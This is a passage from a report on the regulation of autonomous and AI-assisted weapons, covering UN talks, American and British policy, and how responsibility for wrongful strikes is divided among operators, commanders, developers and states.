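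Government experts now have two years to draw up the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, pointing to an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Supporters could also pursue a treaty outside the convention, where a single state cannot block it, but it would not bind states that did not join.

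The talks cover weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that proposes thousands of targets for hurried approval therefore falls largely outside them, and probably outside Directive 3000.09 too. Even a strict new protocol might not affect the practices reported from Gaza and Iran unless it also specified what a person has to do before an approval counts.

### British policy

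In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can supervise the weapon in real time or set limits before use, so the policy permits passing probabilities either to an operator or directly to a control unit. Like the American standard, it leaves officials to decide what the context requires.

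A House of Lords committee recommended in December 2023 that the UK government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined. A definition would make it easier to check which weapons the policy covers, but designers could also adjust a weapon to fall just outside it.

The ministry's internal rules, published in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, cover AI throughout defence, including decision support software, which the American directive mostly leaves out. They require parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI, and the most serious risks must go to higher levels for a decision. An investigator therefore has someone to ask about an advisory system, but the rules don't guarantee that the officer who approves a particular strike has enough time or evidence.

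### Who answers for a wrong strike

Official policies consistently keep people responsible, but many people may be involved in a wrong strike. The Senate draft refers to "ultimate human responsibility" without specifying who bears it. The revised American doctrine is clearer, making commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

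| Possible bearer | What they control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The approval, veto or failure to act | May have had no time or evidence to recognise the error |
| Commander | The pre-set rules, staffing, pace and decision to use the system | May have relied in good faith on wrong data |
| Developer | The hypotheses, displays, warnings and testing | Does not choose the target or keep the military's data up to date |
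| State | All of the above, through its laws, purchases and armed forces | Can pay compensation without changing the system or admitting fault |

The case against blaming operators rests on the principle that people should answer only for what they could control. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model suggests that an operator's influence can be close to zero when the machine is far better at detection. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and shields the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Hawley objected on similar grounds when an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer who had unintentionally caused a launch.

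But an operator with limited influence can still be responsible for some mistakes. An officer who has a contrary reading on the screen, a working radio and two minutes to call the aircraft can reasonably be expected to use them. Responsibility depends on what the operator could have noticed and done in the particular case, which cannot be determined from an average over thousands of cases. The records in the Senate draft also matter for this reason, because without a record of what the operator saw on the screen, investigators may judge the decision by information that only became clear afterwards.

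The philosopher Robert Sparrow went further in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that it would be unethical to use weapons that really choose their own targets. He held that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. In his view, a programmer who warned of such a weapon's limits is not to blame for its choice, neither is a commander who could not predict it, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

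The usual reply is that the commander chose to use the weapon and accepted its known risks, as with artillery that sometimes misses. This reply works well for the air defences in this report, which follow pre-set rules and do not choose in Sparrow's sense. If a commander leaves automatic fire on while passing under an air route, that is a human decision, and investigators can examine it.

Command responsibility, in its strict legal meaning, makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a court would have to look at the commander's own conduct. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so a commander who honestly and reasonably believed a false 95% probability has probably not committed one. The ICRC insists that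 responsibility stays with people, but accepts that decision support systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

Wrongful strikes are harder to defend as honest mistakes when a commander approves many of them. A commander can sincerely believe that a single target is military at a probability of 90%, but after approving 1,000 such strikes, the same commander knows that about 100 will hit the wrong target. Each error may look like an accident, but the total was foreseeable when someone accepted the threshold. This is a strong reason to examine the person who set the threshold and the pace of review, as well as the officer who approved the strike that went wrong.

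Developers also make decisions that operators cannot correct during an attack, such as which hypotheses the software evaluates and whether it displays the age of its data. After Minab, Palantir rejected responsibility for the underlying data. Its position is reasonable if the military knew that Maven did not check for outdated entries, but weaker if the company had encouraged staff to expect such checks. The public evidence on this is inconclusive.

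A developer can also refuse to let its system be used for a particular purpose. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that its AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Ignoring such a warning would make it harder for an armed force to blame the developer and for its commanders to claim that they could not have known the AI was unreliable.

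Relatives of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected the claims against both, largely because American law shields combat activities from such lawsuits. Iran had also taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

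State responsibility does not depend on finding one guilty person, so it can cover errors spread across an old database, an unclear display and a hurried approval. It applies equally whether the probabilities go to a human operator or directly to a control unit. But victims' families usually need their own government to press the claim, and Iran's government took eight years to obtain a settlement even though the case had recordings and a published inquiry.
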